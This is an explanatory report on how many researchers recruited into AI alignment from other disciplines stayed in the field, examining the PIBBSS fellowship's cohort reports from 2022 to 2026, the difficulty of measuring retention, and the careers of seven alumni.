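# What Became of Researchers Recruited into AI Alignment from Other Disciplines

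## Who the alumni are and what counts as staying in alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds that such systems should avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. AI safety is the wider field, which also includes evaluation, governance and misuse. Both rely heavily on machine learning, which builds AI systems by training them on data. But since 2022, several fellowships have recruited physicists, neuroscientists, biologists, philosophers, lawyers and others from outside machine learning to work on alignment for a few months at a time. It is hard to say how many of them stayed, partly because public information is limited and partly because "stayed" can mean several things.

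People argued for bringing other disciplines into alignment before these programs existed. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) argued that alignment methods have to work when real people are involved, so researchers need to understand human rationality, emotion and bias. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that began in 2022, rests on the broader idea that brains, ecosystems and economies all show complex or intelligent behavior, and that the people who study them may know things that apply to advanced AI. The organisers call this a bet and warn that natural systems and machines may differ in ways that undermine the comparison. More recently, *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) argued that machine learning researchers cannot work out alone how AI should complement its users over the long term.

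Some senior academics have taken up alignment research without a fellowship. UK AISI's first 60 alignment grants included one to the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein, a physicist, and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, for a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution and so might be easier to predict.

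*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, identifies translating ideas between fields as the main barrier to cooperation. PIBBSS had this problem in its first summer, when fellows trying to connect a subject like evolutionary biology to present-day AI training needed more technical machine learning than the program managed to teach them.

Programs typically offer a stipend, a mentor and a project for about three months. The organisation behind PIBBSS, now called PrincInt, offered $4,000 a month plus housing support for its summer 2026 fellowship in London. The PIBBSS winter fellowship in Cape Town, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027, pays $3,000 a month and provides accommodation. It is aimed at PhD and postdoctoral researchers, so many fellows presumably arrive with a career under way and a laboratory or department to go back to. Going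 back is easier for them than staying in alignment, which requires a decision and usually a new source of funding.

### Five destinations

Continued alignment work means research on alignment as a job or on a grant. The employer may be a university, a nonprofit or the safety team of a frontier lab. Frontier labs are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable AI models. Return means going back to work in the home field, the discipline the fellow trained or worked in before the program, and no longer doing alignment research. Capabilities work aims mainly to make AI systems more able. The clearest example is work at a frontier lab on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Policy covers work on how governments and other institutions should handle AI. A bridge is a person who keeps a position in the home field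 and also does alignment-related publishing, teaching or organising there.

Retention is the share of a program's alumni doing alignment or safety work at a stated time after the program ended. It includes continued alignment work and bridges, but not capabilities work or a return to the original discipline. Policy work counts if it is about AI safety, because safety includes governance, but a report that covers only people "working in alignment" may well exclude policy staff.

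Whether someone counts as staying in alignment also depends on when they are counted. A fellow living on a six-month follow-up grant is in alignment at month five and may be back in a biology department by month twelve. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting* (Collins, Layton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Council of Graduate Schools, an American association, surveys PhD holders 3, 8 and 15 years after graduation. The oldest PIBBSS alumni finished only four years ago, so none has reached the 8-year point.

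American colleges avoid part of this problem by not judging whether graduates' jobs relate to their degrees. *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) on reporting what graduates do next, rejects any attempt to make that connection because it is open to interpretation. A retention rate requires that judgment, since it measures how many alumni work in jobs related to the program.

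### Three people who fit in two places

Suppose a hypothetical law professor keeps her chair after a fellowship and now writes on AI liability. Whether she has stayed in alignment depends on whether the field includes liability. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) divides its agenda into evaluations, technical interventions and institutional frameworks, and addresses the frameworks mainly to governance and legal researchers. Liability rules seem to belong under institutional frameworks, which would make her a bridge. Someone who uses "alignment" only for research on the AI systems themselves would classify her as returned, because her work is still legal research.

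A hypothetical physicist has joined a frontier lab's pretraining team and spends one day a week on alignment. Classified by his main job, he works on capabilities. Collins and colleagues describe two surveys by the US National Science Foundation that count more than the main job: one asks new PhDs for a primary and a secondary work activity, and the other records activities that take up at least 10% of a person's working time. The physicist spends 20% of his time on alignment, so under a 10% rule he has stayed in the field. But he also spends four days out of five making models more capable, which some people in alignment would consider more important, so it is better to record both activities than to choose one.

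The last of the three is a neuroscientist who has returned to her old laboratory and thinks about alignment in the evenings. Judged by employment, she has left alignment, but she can truthfully say on a survey that she is "still engaged" with it. Unpaid work isn't always trivial in this field, where forum posts are a normal way to publish. The PIBBSS organisers complained that their first fellows too often aimed for papers rather than posts. A reasonable rule would be to count her only if her evening work produces something other people can read.

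In a hypothetical cohort of 20 that includes these three, the other 17 are clear cases: eight do alignment research full time, two work on AI safety policy, six have returned to their home fields, and one does only capabilities work.

| Who counts as having stayed | Alumni | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Those whose main job is alignment research | 8 | 40% |
| The same, plus those whose main job is AI safety policy | 10 | 50% |
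| The same, plus the law professor and the physicist | 12 | 60% |
| The same, plus the neuroscientist | 13 | 65% |

Everyone in the cohort has the same job in the top row as in the bottom one. Each person in a group this small accounts for five percentage points, so a few judgement calls about who counts as staying can move the program's retention rate from a minority of its fellows to about two thirds.

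People who code real career records disagree in much the same way. In *Applying inter-rater reliability to improve consistency in classifying PhD career outcomes* (2020), Stayart, Brandt and colleagues gave six university careers staff the same 572 records of biomedical PhD alumni. All six agreed on the sector of employment, such as academia or government, for 77% of the records. They all agreed on the general type of career, such as research or teaching, for 55%, and on the specific job function for 36%. At least five of the six agreed on job function for 73%. The team then rewrote its guidance, including the rules for people with several roles, and agreement improved in a second round with 219 new records, though agreement on job function still fell just short of the team's threshold for reliable coding.

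Whether someone "still does alignment" is closer to a question about job function than about sector, so there is reason to expect less agreement on it than on sector, particularly where a program has published no rules. Comparing programs is also difficult. Collins and colleagues reviewed 13 systems for classifying PhD careers and found no two with fully equivalent categories, even though those systems had written definitions.

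### How programs find out where people went

The denominator of a percentage is the full group it is a share of, such as all alumni or only those who answered a survey. The response rate is the share of survey recipients who answered.

Suppose the invented program surveys its 20 alumni and 12 reply: nine of the ten people in full-time alignment or safety policy work, the law professor, and two who have gone back to their old fields. The professor says she still works on alignment or safety. The program can then report that 83% of respondents (10 of 12) still do, with a response rate of 60%. The true figure for all 20 alumni could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how many of the eight who didn't reply also stayed. Readers need the response rate as well as the 83% to calculate that range.

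People who stay in alignment may be more likely to answer surveys than those who leave. Evidence on university graduates mostly points that way. *Using State Workforce Data to Report Graduate Outcomes* (Bryant, 2021) cites earlier analyses in which successful graduates responded more often. *Only Successful Graduates Respond to Tracer Studies* (Heidemann, 2011) disputes this for Germany, having found no fundamental differences between graduates who replied at once and those who replied only after reminders. But late repliers may be a poor stand-in for people who never reply. *Reflecting on Graduate Outcomes survey response rates in unpredictable times*, from HESA, the British agency for higher education statistics, points out that a higher response rate does not guarantee less bias.

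The worry is stronger with alignment fellows because the survey comes from the program itself, and a physicist who has lost interest in alignment has little reason to open the email. Sending the survey to old work addresses makes this worse. *Building the English health visitor workforce*, a survey of retention among specialist nurses, went mostly to personal email addresses to avoid favoring those who had stayed in the profession.

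Public profiles, chiefly on LinkedIn, can be checked without a reply from alumni, but they can introduce a different bias. Bryant describes this problem at Western Washington University, where staff filled gaps in the graduate survey by looking people up on LinkedIn and adding those with a recent job listed. This could only add people with jobs, so it raised the employment rate. The university's separate alumni survey, which had a higher response rate, gave employment rates 5% to 9% lower, although it also reached graduates somewhat later. A fellowship would make a similar mistake if it searched for alumni with "AI safety" in their job titles and left everyone else out of the denominator.

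Profiles may also be inaccurate. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, compared successive versions of 29 million American LinkedIn profiles and found that 19.7% of users had rewritten the title or description of a job after leaving it. In technology the share was nearly one in three. Half of these edits came more than four years after the job ended. They clustered around changes of employer and often added AI terms. A former fellow applying for safety jobs has an incentive to describe an old neuroscience post as AI-related.

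People also update their profiles late. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses profile data that the supplier corrected for late updates by checking them against companies' reported headcounts. A program with 20 alumni has nothing comparable to check against, but it can confirm each finding with the person concerned, as NACE recommends, or grade its own searches. *Where do our students go?*, a study of German medical graduates, graded each search result as reliable, unreliable or not found, and analysed only the reliable ones. This reduces the risk of confusing two people with the same name, but it still leaves out the graduates who weren't found.

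Even an accurate, current profile is little help in classifying the borderline cases. The law professor's profile will probably list a chair in law and not mention alignment. The physicist's will list a frontier lab, which a hurried coder could classify as either safety or capabilities work.

Organisers know things that no profile shows, such as who is still writing a paper with a mentor, and those running a small program can often say from memory what most of its fellows are doing. But they tend to give too much weight to the fellows who keep in touch, and they tend to judge early and with a stake in the answer. The PIBBSS retrospective on the first fellowship reports what the organisers "believe" about its effect on fellows' careers and mentions an application for money to run it again. The organisers also acknowledged that it was "largely too early to tell" about long-term commitment to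 alignment.

The same retrospective credits the fellowship with a counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what alumni did and what they would have done without the program. Counting where people ended up can't establish this effect. The law professor might have turned to AI liability without the fellowship, and she would still raise the retention rate by the same amount.

Recruitment notices rely on selected success stories. The call for the PIBBSS winter fellowship mentions past fellows who went on to Anthropic, the AI Security Institute, Oxford, Harvard and Google. Such a list is good evidence that those routes exist, but it doesn't show what share of fellows took them. An employer's name also isn't enough to tell which of the five destinations applies. A post at Oxford could be alignment research or a return to philosophy, and a job at Google could fall under almost any of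 the five.

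## The PIBBSS fellowship: what each cohort reported, 2022 to 2026

The PIBBSS fellowship is the longest-running program built to bring people from other disciplines into alignment. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded the organisation that runs it, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), in 2021. The fellowship has run every summer since 2022.

PIBBSS never aimed only to keep fellows in the field. Before the first summer, it had four aims: to bring ideas from the fellows' disciplines to alignment researchers, to attract talented people to alignment or AI governance, to build bridges between alignment and other fields, and to find out whether this kind of research was worth supporting. A biologist who taught her mentor something useful and then returned permanently to biology would further the first aim but lower the retention rate.

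### 2022: twenty fellows and three estimates

The first cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. By the organisers' approximate count, five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. The list has no lawyers or political theorists, and the organisers counted their weak recruitment from the theoretical social sciences among the program's failures. Many fellows started out knowing little or nothing about AI risk, and a six-week reading group introduced them to it before the fellowship.

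Afterwards PIBBSS estimated what the summer had achieved. At least 6 to 10 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, at least 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment, and the fellowship had had a significant counterfactual effect on 12. As shares of the cohort, these are 30% to 50%, 55% to 75%, and 60%. ("At least 6 to 10" is an odd way to put it. Presumably the organisers were sure of six and thought ten likely.)

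The organisers attributed the last figure, 12 fellows (60%), to how little many of them had known about AI risk beforehand. It could therefore include someone who learned a great deal and went straight back to her old field, and the organisers didn't claim that 60% of the fellows went into alignment. The count of 11 to 15 fellows with significant exposure doesn't measure retention either, since the organisers expected only "some of them" to keep engaging with the field.

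The organisers gave examples of career outcomes but no totals. Some fellows had changed research direction or career, some had taken jobs, and some had started helping to build up the alignment field. One was organising a workshop on AI risk at the 2023 ALife conference, a meeting for research on artificial life, and three were writing an introduction to AI risk for physicists and biologists. Both projects connect AI risk to other fields, but they are short, and a fellow could finish either one and then drop the subject. The organisers also counted three to five long-term collaborations among fellows and mentors, which are better evidence that fellows stayed, although they didn't say how many fellows were involved.

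Before the fellowship began, one doubt was that people from such varied fields would be much less likely to commit to alignment in the long term. The organisers later wrote that they hadn't seen this doubt confirmed, but that it was too early to tell. The caveat deserves more weight than the reassurance, because they were writing less than a year after the fellowship ended, and little could have confirmed the doubt by then. A fellow who had arrived in the middle of a PhD would most likely still have been working on it.

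They also suspected that much of the program's value would come from a few "hits", such as a senior scholar who would not otherwise have worked on alignment. If so, the program could succeed with a low retention rate, and an average over 20 people would hide the one or two who mattered most. That is a fair reason not to judge the fellowship by retention alone, but a funder would still want the rate to estimate how many fellowships it takes to produce a hit.

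### 2023: more experience and "lasting commitment"

The second cohort was slightly smaller, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. According to the organisers, Nora and Dusan (2024), average research experience rose by about three years, and the typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student or a postdoc. They gave no count by discipline, but most projects concerned natural or biological systems. The organisers had more success in neuroscience, evolutionary theory, natural philosophy and dynamical systems (the mathematics of how things change over time) than in the social sciences, although an assistant professor of law was an exception.

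The organisers also changed the program. Fellows spent the second six weeks together in Prague, wrote three progress reports and presented their work at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. Research output is the best documented part of the 2023 record, with an appendix that describes the work of all 18 fellows by name and notes that one submitted nothing in writing.

There is no such list for what the 18 did next. Nora and Dusan wrote that they were "positively surprised by the degree of lasting commitment" to AI risk among the fellows. They also believed that the program had done better than in 2022 at producing counterfactual moves into AI risk research. This is the reverse of the earlier worry. The fellowship ended in mid-September 2023. The organisers based their post on an internal report from that month and published it while they were choosing fellows for summer 2024,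 so they had followed these people for at most about nine months after the program.

Some of the destinations mentioned in the post were also temporary. Fellows had published work on AI safety, taught university courses on it, joined safety organisations such as Apart, entered other programs such as Astra, or become research affiliates at PIBBSS. PIBBSS took on its first affiliates in January 2024, and affiliateships then generally lasted about six months. An affiliate was therefore doing alignment work when the post came out, but with funding from PIBBSS, which was also the organisation reporting the commitment.

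The phrase "our fellows have gone on to" comes without numbers, so it could describe four people or fourteen. If more of the 2023 cohort did stay, selection may be part of the reason. After the first summer, the organisers had planned to be more careful about admitting people with competing academic or professional commitments, who are among the people most likely to leave.

### 2024: twelve projects

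The third fellowship took place in London at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers. PIBBSS listed 12 projects, each under one person's name, so the cohort presumably had 12 members. One was part-time. Another was a journalist who spent the summer studying AI safety to prepare for future reporting. He doesn't clearly fit any of the five destinations. He may be closest to a bridge if he goes on to write about AI safety for a general audience, but a coder who looked only for researchers would probably leave him out.

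The organisers reported that "multiple" early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety, and they singled out six fellows for praise. For three of the six they described some change of career or direction:

- A biomedical researcher had moved into AI safety, which the organisers considered highly counterfactual.
- A computer scientist had received a postdoctoral offer as a direct result of the fellowship. The appendix to the same post calls the offer informal.
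- An assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto had taken up a research agenda related to AI safety and planned to continue collaborating on it. He might also supervise PhD students in the area.

The organisers praised the other three mainly for their research, and in one case noted that the project fitted the fellow's existing trajectory. Three out of 12 is 25%, but the true share was probably higher, because "several fellows" had found ways to continue their research at universities or research organisations. Even 25% is an uncertain minimum, since an informal offer isn't a job. The word "transition" can also apply loosely. The mathematician changed what he worked on but kept his existing post, which makes him a bridge, whereas the biomedical researcher appears to have changed fields.

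The 2024 post gives survey results for mentors. Six of eight rated their project's outcome at least 7 out of 10, and eight of nine were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. The organisers also surveyed mentors in 2022, and eight of the ten who replied thought mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. Neither year's reporting shows how many fellows were still working on alignment.

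PIBBSS offered funders a full version of the 2024 report, which may include career outcomes that are not in the public version.

### 2025 and 2026: plans without results

When recruiting for 2025, PIBBSS wrote that it had supported around 50 researchers through the fellowship. The first three cohorts had 20, 18 and 12 fellows, a total of 50.

The public documents for the 2025 cohort mostly describe plans. In a funding request, PIBBSS budgeted for 10 fellows in its cheapest scenario, at $1.2 million for the whole organisation over a year, and for 20 in its main scenario, at $3 million over 18 months. It also announced a track for research on cooperation among AI systems, with up to six places and support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended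 three grants totalling $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship. That total is between the two budgets, which is consistent with a cohort of 10 to 20 fellows but doesn't confirm its size.

The organisation does not appear to have published a retrospective on 2025 like the ones for the first three summers, although by then the program had more money and several years of alumni to ask.

The wait is easier to understand for the summer 2026 cohort, because the fellows finished only in September and few will have settled into whatever comes next. Some assessment may follow, since Principles of Intelligence advertised early in 2026 for a research manager whose duties would include evaluating that year's fellowship. The winter cohort of about 20 is still under way.

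### Seventy-three alumni out of how many?

In its call for the winter cohort, PIBBSS (2026) wrote that "over 73 alumni" had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. This is the organisation's broadest claim about where its fellows went, but the call does not give the total number of alumni.

The 2026 summer fellows were still in London when applications closed on July 20, 2026, so they were not yet alumni. An unofficial copy of the Principles of Intelligence homepage, apparently saved in February 2026, already shows the number 73. If both dates are right, the figure covers the 50 people from the first three summers plus the 2025 cohort, all of whom had finished by the end of 2025.

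The table shows three possible sizes for that cohort. The funding request gives 10 and 20, and a cohort of 23 would bring the total to exactly 73. The last two columns add about 20 fellows for summer 2026, the usual cohort size according to the homepage copy.

| Assumed 2025 cohort | Fellows, 2022 to 2025 | 73 as a share | Fellows, including summer 2026 | 73 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 122% | 80 | 91% |
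| 20 | 70 | 104% | 90 | 81% |
| 23 | 73 | 100% | 93 | 78% |

If the 2025 cohort had 10 or 20 fellows, the program would have reported more successful alumni than it had alumni in total. The simplest explanation is that the cohort had 23 fellows and that 73 is the number of people who had ever completed the fellowship. In that case, the statement means only that all former fellows went on to do something in one of four very broad categories.

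Alternatively, the 73 may include people from PIBBSS's other programs. It also runs the affiliate program and a six-week applied mathematics residency with a group called Iliad. PIBBSS may use "alumni" this broadly, because in the funding request it gave the research organisation Simplex as an example of what its alumni had founded, and the founder it named was an affiliate. Some affiliates had been fellows first, so adding the two groups could count the same person twice. If the 73 do include people from other programs, the number of former fellows among them is unknown.

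Dividing 73 by all the fellows to date, as in the last column of the table, compares an old count with a newer total. The result, roughly 80% or 90%, is therefore not a reliable retention rate. It falls each time another cohort finishes, whatever the earlier fellows are doing.

Even with a reliable denominator, the 73 would not give a retention rate, because it includes alumni who went on to roles in academia. Most PhD and postdoctoral researchers can be expected to stay at universities with or without a fellowship. If all 20 fellows from 2022 had returned to their departments and done no further work on AI, retention would have been zero, but PIBBSS could still have truthfully reported that 20 alumni had gone on to roles in academia.

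Some fellows already had their academic roles when they arrived, including the law professor in the 2023 cohort and the mathematician in the 2024 cohort, who were both assistant professors. Both took up research related to AI safety, so they belong in a retention rate as bridges. A colleague who kept a similar post but lost interest in AI would not belong in that rate, although the 73 would include all three.

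The other categories are less of a problem. Government work counts toward retention if it concerns AI safety, as a job at the AI Security Institute normally would. Independent research is harder to check because there is no employer, and the phrase can cover people between jobs as well as people on two-year grants. Only "AI safety labs" clearly implies that someone stayed in the field, and PIBBSS has not said how many of the 73 work at one.

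A change in wording also suggests that this number is a headcount with a description attached, rather than the result of a survey of alumni. On the copied homepage, the 73 had found places in government, AI safety labs and universities. The later call added independent research to the list, but the only change to the number was the word "over" before it. The new category should have raised the count unless it was empty, and PIBBSS had been telling applicants since the 2025 call that some fellows went into independent research. Both versions are publicity, however, and whoever wrote them may not have chosen the categories carefully.

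### What other people in the field noticed

People outside the staff commented on the funding request. Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on the admissions team, wrote that when he met an impressive newcomer to AI safety, they had quite often entered the field or become a professional in it through PIBBSS. Ryan Kidd of MATS, another alignment training program, gave $25,000. He thought PIBBSS had a decent record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, and he named three people whose work he considered highlights.

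These comments are reasonable evidence that PIBBSS has had some successes, but much weaker evidence about the typical fellow. Leech meets people through their work in AI safety, so he would have little occasion to run into a former fellow who had gone back to ecology. One of the three people Kidd highlights, the founder of Simplex, came through the affiliate program rather than the fellowship. Even if all three had been fellows, they would be only 6% of the first 50.

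PIBBSS does not appear to have published a follow-up of any whole cohort that gives each fellow's main work at a stated date and the number of fellows it couldn't trace. This would not be a large job, since the 2023 and 2024 retrospectives name all 30 fellows from those years and the organisation says it maintains an active alumni network. Outsiders have made a start with a dataset of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, including 31 people from PIBBSS. The 2022 cohort would be the most useful to trace in full, because its organisers recorded a doubt about whether people from so many fields would commit to alignment, and four years is long enough to check.

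## Career paths of individual PIBBSS alumni

Some PIBBSS alumni can be traced through university pages, interviews and papers, even without a full follow-up of any cohort. The careers of the seven people below show which paths exist, but they are not a random sample and can't show how common each path is. PIBBSS itself picked out most of the seven as successes. Its funding request named Gabriel Weil, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Adam Shai among the senior academics it was helping into AI safety. Its post on the 2024 fellowship praised Agustín Martinez Suñé and Matthew Clarke, and its homepage carries a testimonial from Jan Kirchner. Paul Riechers is included because he and Shai founded Simplex, a research organisation.

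| Person | Home field | Role in the program | Latest post on public record | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Kirchner | Neuroscience | Fellow, probably 2022 | Researcher at Anthropic (February 2026) | Continued alignment work |
| Matthew Clarke | Cancer biology | Fellow, 2024 | Research fellow at SPAR, visitor at University College London (undated) | Continued alignment work |
| Agustín Martinez Suñé | Computer science | Fellow, 2024 | Research associate at Oxford (undated) | Continued alignment work |
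| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | Affiliate | Research lead at Simplex (undated) | Continued alignment work |
| Paul Riechers | Theoretical physics | Shai's co-founder | Research lead at Simplex (undated) | Continued alignment work |
| Yevgeny Liokumovich | Mathematics | Fellow, 2024 | University of Toronto mathematics department (autumn 2026) | Bridge |
| Gabriel Weil | Law | Fellow, 2023 | Associate professor at Touro University (February 2026) | Bridge, with policy work |

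Only Liokumovich's entry dates from late 2026. The others may have moved since, especially those whose pages have no date.

### Five people who changed fields

Jan Kirchner began as a PhD student in computational neuroscience in Frankfurt, researching how connections and activity patterns form in the developing visual cortex. He was probably a fellow in 2022, since he wasn't in the 2023 or 2024 cohort and was mentoring a fellow by 2023. In his testimonial for Principles of Intelligence, he credits the program with introducing him to the alignment community and giving him the foundation he needed to move into the field. He doesn't mention his fellowship project.

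He seems to have worked next at OpenAI. According to the Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner* page, he contributed to two OpenAI projects, weak-to-strong generalization and the GPT-4 technical report. In weak-to-strong generalization, a smaller model supervises a more capable one, as a way to prepare for when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. He now works on alignment and model safety at Anthropic. Although he is credited on GPT-4, most of his listed research is about supervising or checking models, so he counts as having continued in alignment work.

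Kirchner's neuroscience background is less visible in that research than in his mentoring. Nischal Mainali, the 2023 fellow he mentored, applied geometric methods from neuroscience to large language models. Kirchner told PIBBSS that the findings mattered for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. His profile on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as Jan, still describes him as a PhD student in Frankfurt, which could give the impression that he never left neuroscience.

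Matthew Clarke came from cancer research. During his PhD at Cambridge, he used computational network models to look for more effective combinations of breast cancer treatments. As a postdoc at University College London, he worked on predicting how cancers evolve and become resistant to treatment.

His fellowship project was about sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to break up a language model's internal activity into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. Features are easiest to interpret if they are independent, and Clarke tested whether they are independent in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (2024). He found that features occur together more often than chance would predict, even in large autoencoders, although the problem shrinks as autoencoders get bigger. Some groups of features jointly represent something like the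 days of the week or a position in a web address, and only some of these groups can be understood one feature at a time. Clarke says the new work draws on his existing interest in computational modeling and complex systems. It is fairly similar to looking for drug combinations, which also requires studying parts of a network together.

Clarke's last recorded posts are a research fellowship at SPAR (a mentored research program in AI safety) and a visitor's position at UCL. The fellowship may be temporary, and the UCL position suggests that he still has ties to his old university. He lists preprints on lung cancer alongside his interpretability work, but these could be from earlier projects, because biology papers often take years to appear. He describes interpretability as his current research and the cancer postdoc as past work, so continued alignment work is the best fit. If he still does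 some cancer modeling, he is closer to a bridge between the two fields.

Agustín Martinez Suñé came from a field closer to AI alignment. He did his PhD in computer science at the University of Buenos Aires, specializing in formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system will behave as specified. He then worked at the company Nethermind, where he helped develop a tool for verifying smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. As a fellow, he combined language models with symbolic planners. A language model can interpret a loosely worded request but offers no guarantee about what it will do next, whereas a planner works out a sequence of actions under explicit rules. He aimed to create an AI agent with measurable safety guarantees, applying the idea of guaranteed behavior from formal methods.

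Martinez Suñé is now a research associate in computer science at Oxford, so the informal postdoc offer that PIBBSS reported in 2024 apparently became a job. He credits the fellowship with leading him to focus on formal verification and AI safety, but on an old, undated page at Buenos Aires he wrote that he was "currently transitioning" to a career in AI safety. If he wrote that before the summer of 2024, he had already decided to move, and the fellowship helped him do it. He has since started a project called SafePlanBench, which he listed on the funding site Manifund. PIBBSS also reported that he had begun setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina, his home country.

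Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex to study how neural networks represent the world, and both now lead research there. The Astera Institute supports the organisation. According to MATS, where both have been mentors, Shai has a PhD from Caltech and spent more than a decade in experimental and computational neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. Riechers has a PhD in theoretical physics from the University of California, Davis, and spent five years as a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

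Simplex grew out of a finding by Shai, Riechers and their colleagues about neural networks that had learned only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequence comes from a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be certain which state the process is in, but can assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every symbol. Each set of probabilities is a point in space, and the points the observer can reach form a shape. The researchers found the same shape in the networks' internal activity. The theory of what an ideal predictor has to keep track of came from physics, and Shai's background was in a field that routinely looks for such structure in recordings of neural activity.

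Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate, and the organisation's research staff helped him run his experiments faster and better. Riechers's move into AI safety is harder to attribute to any one program. PIBBSS credits one of its board members with bringing him into the field, but he was also a scholar at MATS. Neither man should be counted in the summer fellowship's retention rate. But they founded Simplex, which has effects that a count of alumni would not show, because it employs other researchers and its founders' MATS projects are open to people with a PhD in any field.

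None of these five seems to have been a professor when he first encountered PIBBSS. They were students, postdocs, engineers or research staff, and most would soon have needed a new post anyway. The two others who were already professors kept their professorships.

### The mathematician

Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician in the 2024 cohort, had worked mainly on the geometry of surfaces and curved spaces. His project was in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior. The usual statistical approximations fail for these models. The sets of equivalent parameters have corners and crossings, so the subject suits a geometer. The statistician Sumio Watanabe found a formula for how well such a model accounts for its data as the amount of data grows, and Liokumovich worked on the formula's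 lower-order terms.

For the next two years, Liokumovich's public record was mostly mathematics. He taught real analysis and multivariable calculus in the autumn of 2024, and journals kept publishing his geometry papers, including two in 2026. On his own page, he lists only two papers on AI safety and interpretability, a January 2024 preprint from before the fellowship and a July 2026 preprint about how language models represent the sky. Anyone checking his publications and courses in the summer of 2025 would probably have concluded that he had returned to mathematics.

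That would have been wrong, or at least too early, because much of his work on AI safety became visible only about two years after the fellowship. In the autumn of 2026 he is teaching a graduate course on mathematics for AI safety at the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. The institute's *Lecture 05* (2026) page lists the fifth lecture for September 28. He now lists AI safety first among his research interests and is looking for master's and PhD students to work on it. He also helps run one seminar on mathematics and AI and another on geometry.

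His page also has a heading for postdocs in a joint program between the Fields Institute and Principles of Intelligence. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* page advertised these as two-year posts paying 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year, conditional on funding, and open to people with PhDs in mathematics, statistics, physics, computer science or neuroscience. For a physicist leaving a three-month fellowship, two years of salary at a mathematics institute is a much easier next step than a string of short grants, and a former fellow has helped make that step available, at least in Toronto.

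Of the seven, Liokumovich most clearly connects his original field to AI alignment, but it is less clear how much of this is due to the fellowship. His January 2024 preprint was about whether AI agents that don't seek power will stay that way, so he was already working on AI safety when he arrived. PIBBSS makes the narrower claim that he might not otherwise have taken up a research agenda that suited his expertise so well, which could still be true.

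### The law professor

Gabriel Weil's career resembles that of the hypothetical law professor. He has degrees in law and environmental law. According to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of his Harvard talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, before joining Touro's law school. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Liability for AI Harms*, he said that before the 2023 fellowship he had known people who worried about AI risk but had not worked on it professionally himself.

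His project applied tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to AI companies. Under negligence, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability for harm caused by misaligned AI, which would make the developer pay however careful it had been. But some risks are too large for any company or insurer to cover, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. He therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller disasters that could have been far worse. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), another podcast interview, calls these disasters "nearly catastrophic". Such damages would give companies a reason to prevent near misses, and the hope is that the same precautions will also prevent catastrophes.

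Weil's formula for the damages includes what he calls an elasticity, which measures how much the uninsurable risk falls when a company reduces the harm for which courts can make it pay. If a precaution cuts both by 10%, the elasticity is one. But a company might find it cheapest to avoid lawsuits by no longer releasing its models and using them only in-house. The lawsuits would stop, but the uninsurable risk might not fall at all, and the elasticity would be close to zero. Weil accepts that his proposal would then do little good. He sees no strong reason to expect this but can't rule it out, and he would consider requiring liability insurance for internal use as well.

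Weil already knew the legal doctrine because he taught torts. He had also encountered a similar problem in climate policy, where drivers suffer only a tiny share of the damage from their cars' emissions. He uses this example to explain why companies competing for customers may neglect harm to everyone else.

Classified by employer, Weil went back to his old field. He returned to Touro, which had promoted him from assistant to associate professor by February 2026. Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* mentions that he teaches torts, environmental law and climate change, along with a new class called "Law and AI". It also mentions an Open Philanthropy grant that pays for a research assistant, travel and other research costs. The new class and the grant-funded research are bridge activities, which cost a funder little if the university keeps paying his salary.

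He has also done a good deal of policy work:

- Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, welcomed the bill but argued that it should have made developers of frontier models strictly liable for harm.
- Weil (2025), in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224*, supported a Rhode Island bill on liability for AI conduct that would make a human liable.
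- Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, told the state's advisers that insurance probably won't work as a safeguard without liability behind it.
- He joined the board of an advocacy group in January 2025, as the Center for AI Policy's *Gabriel Weil* page records.

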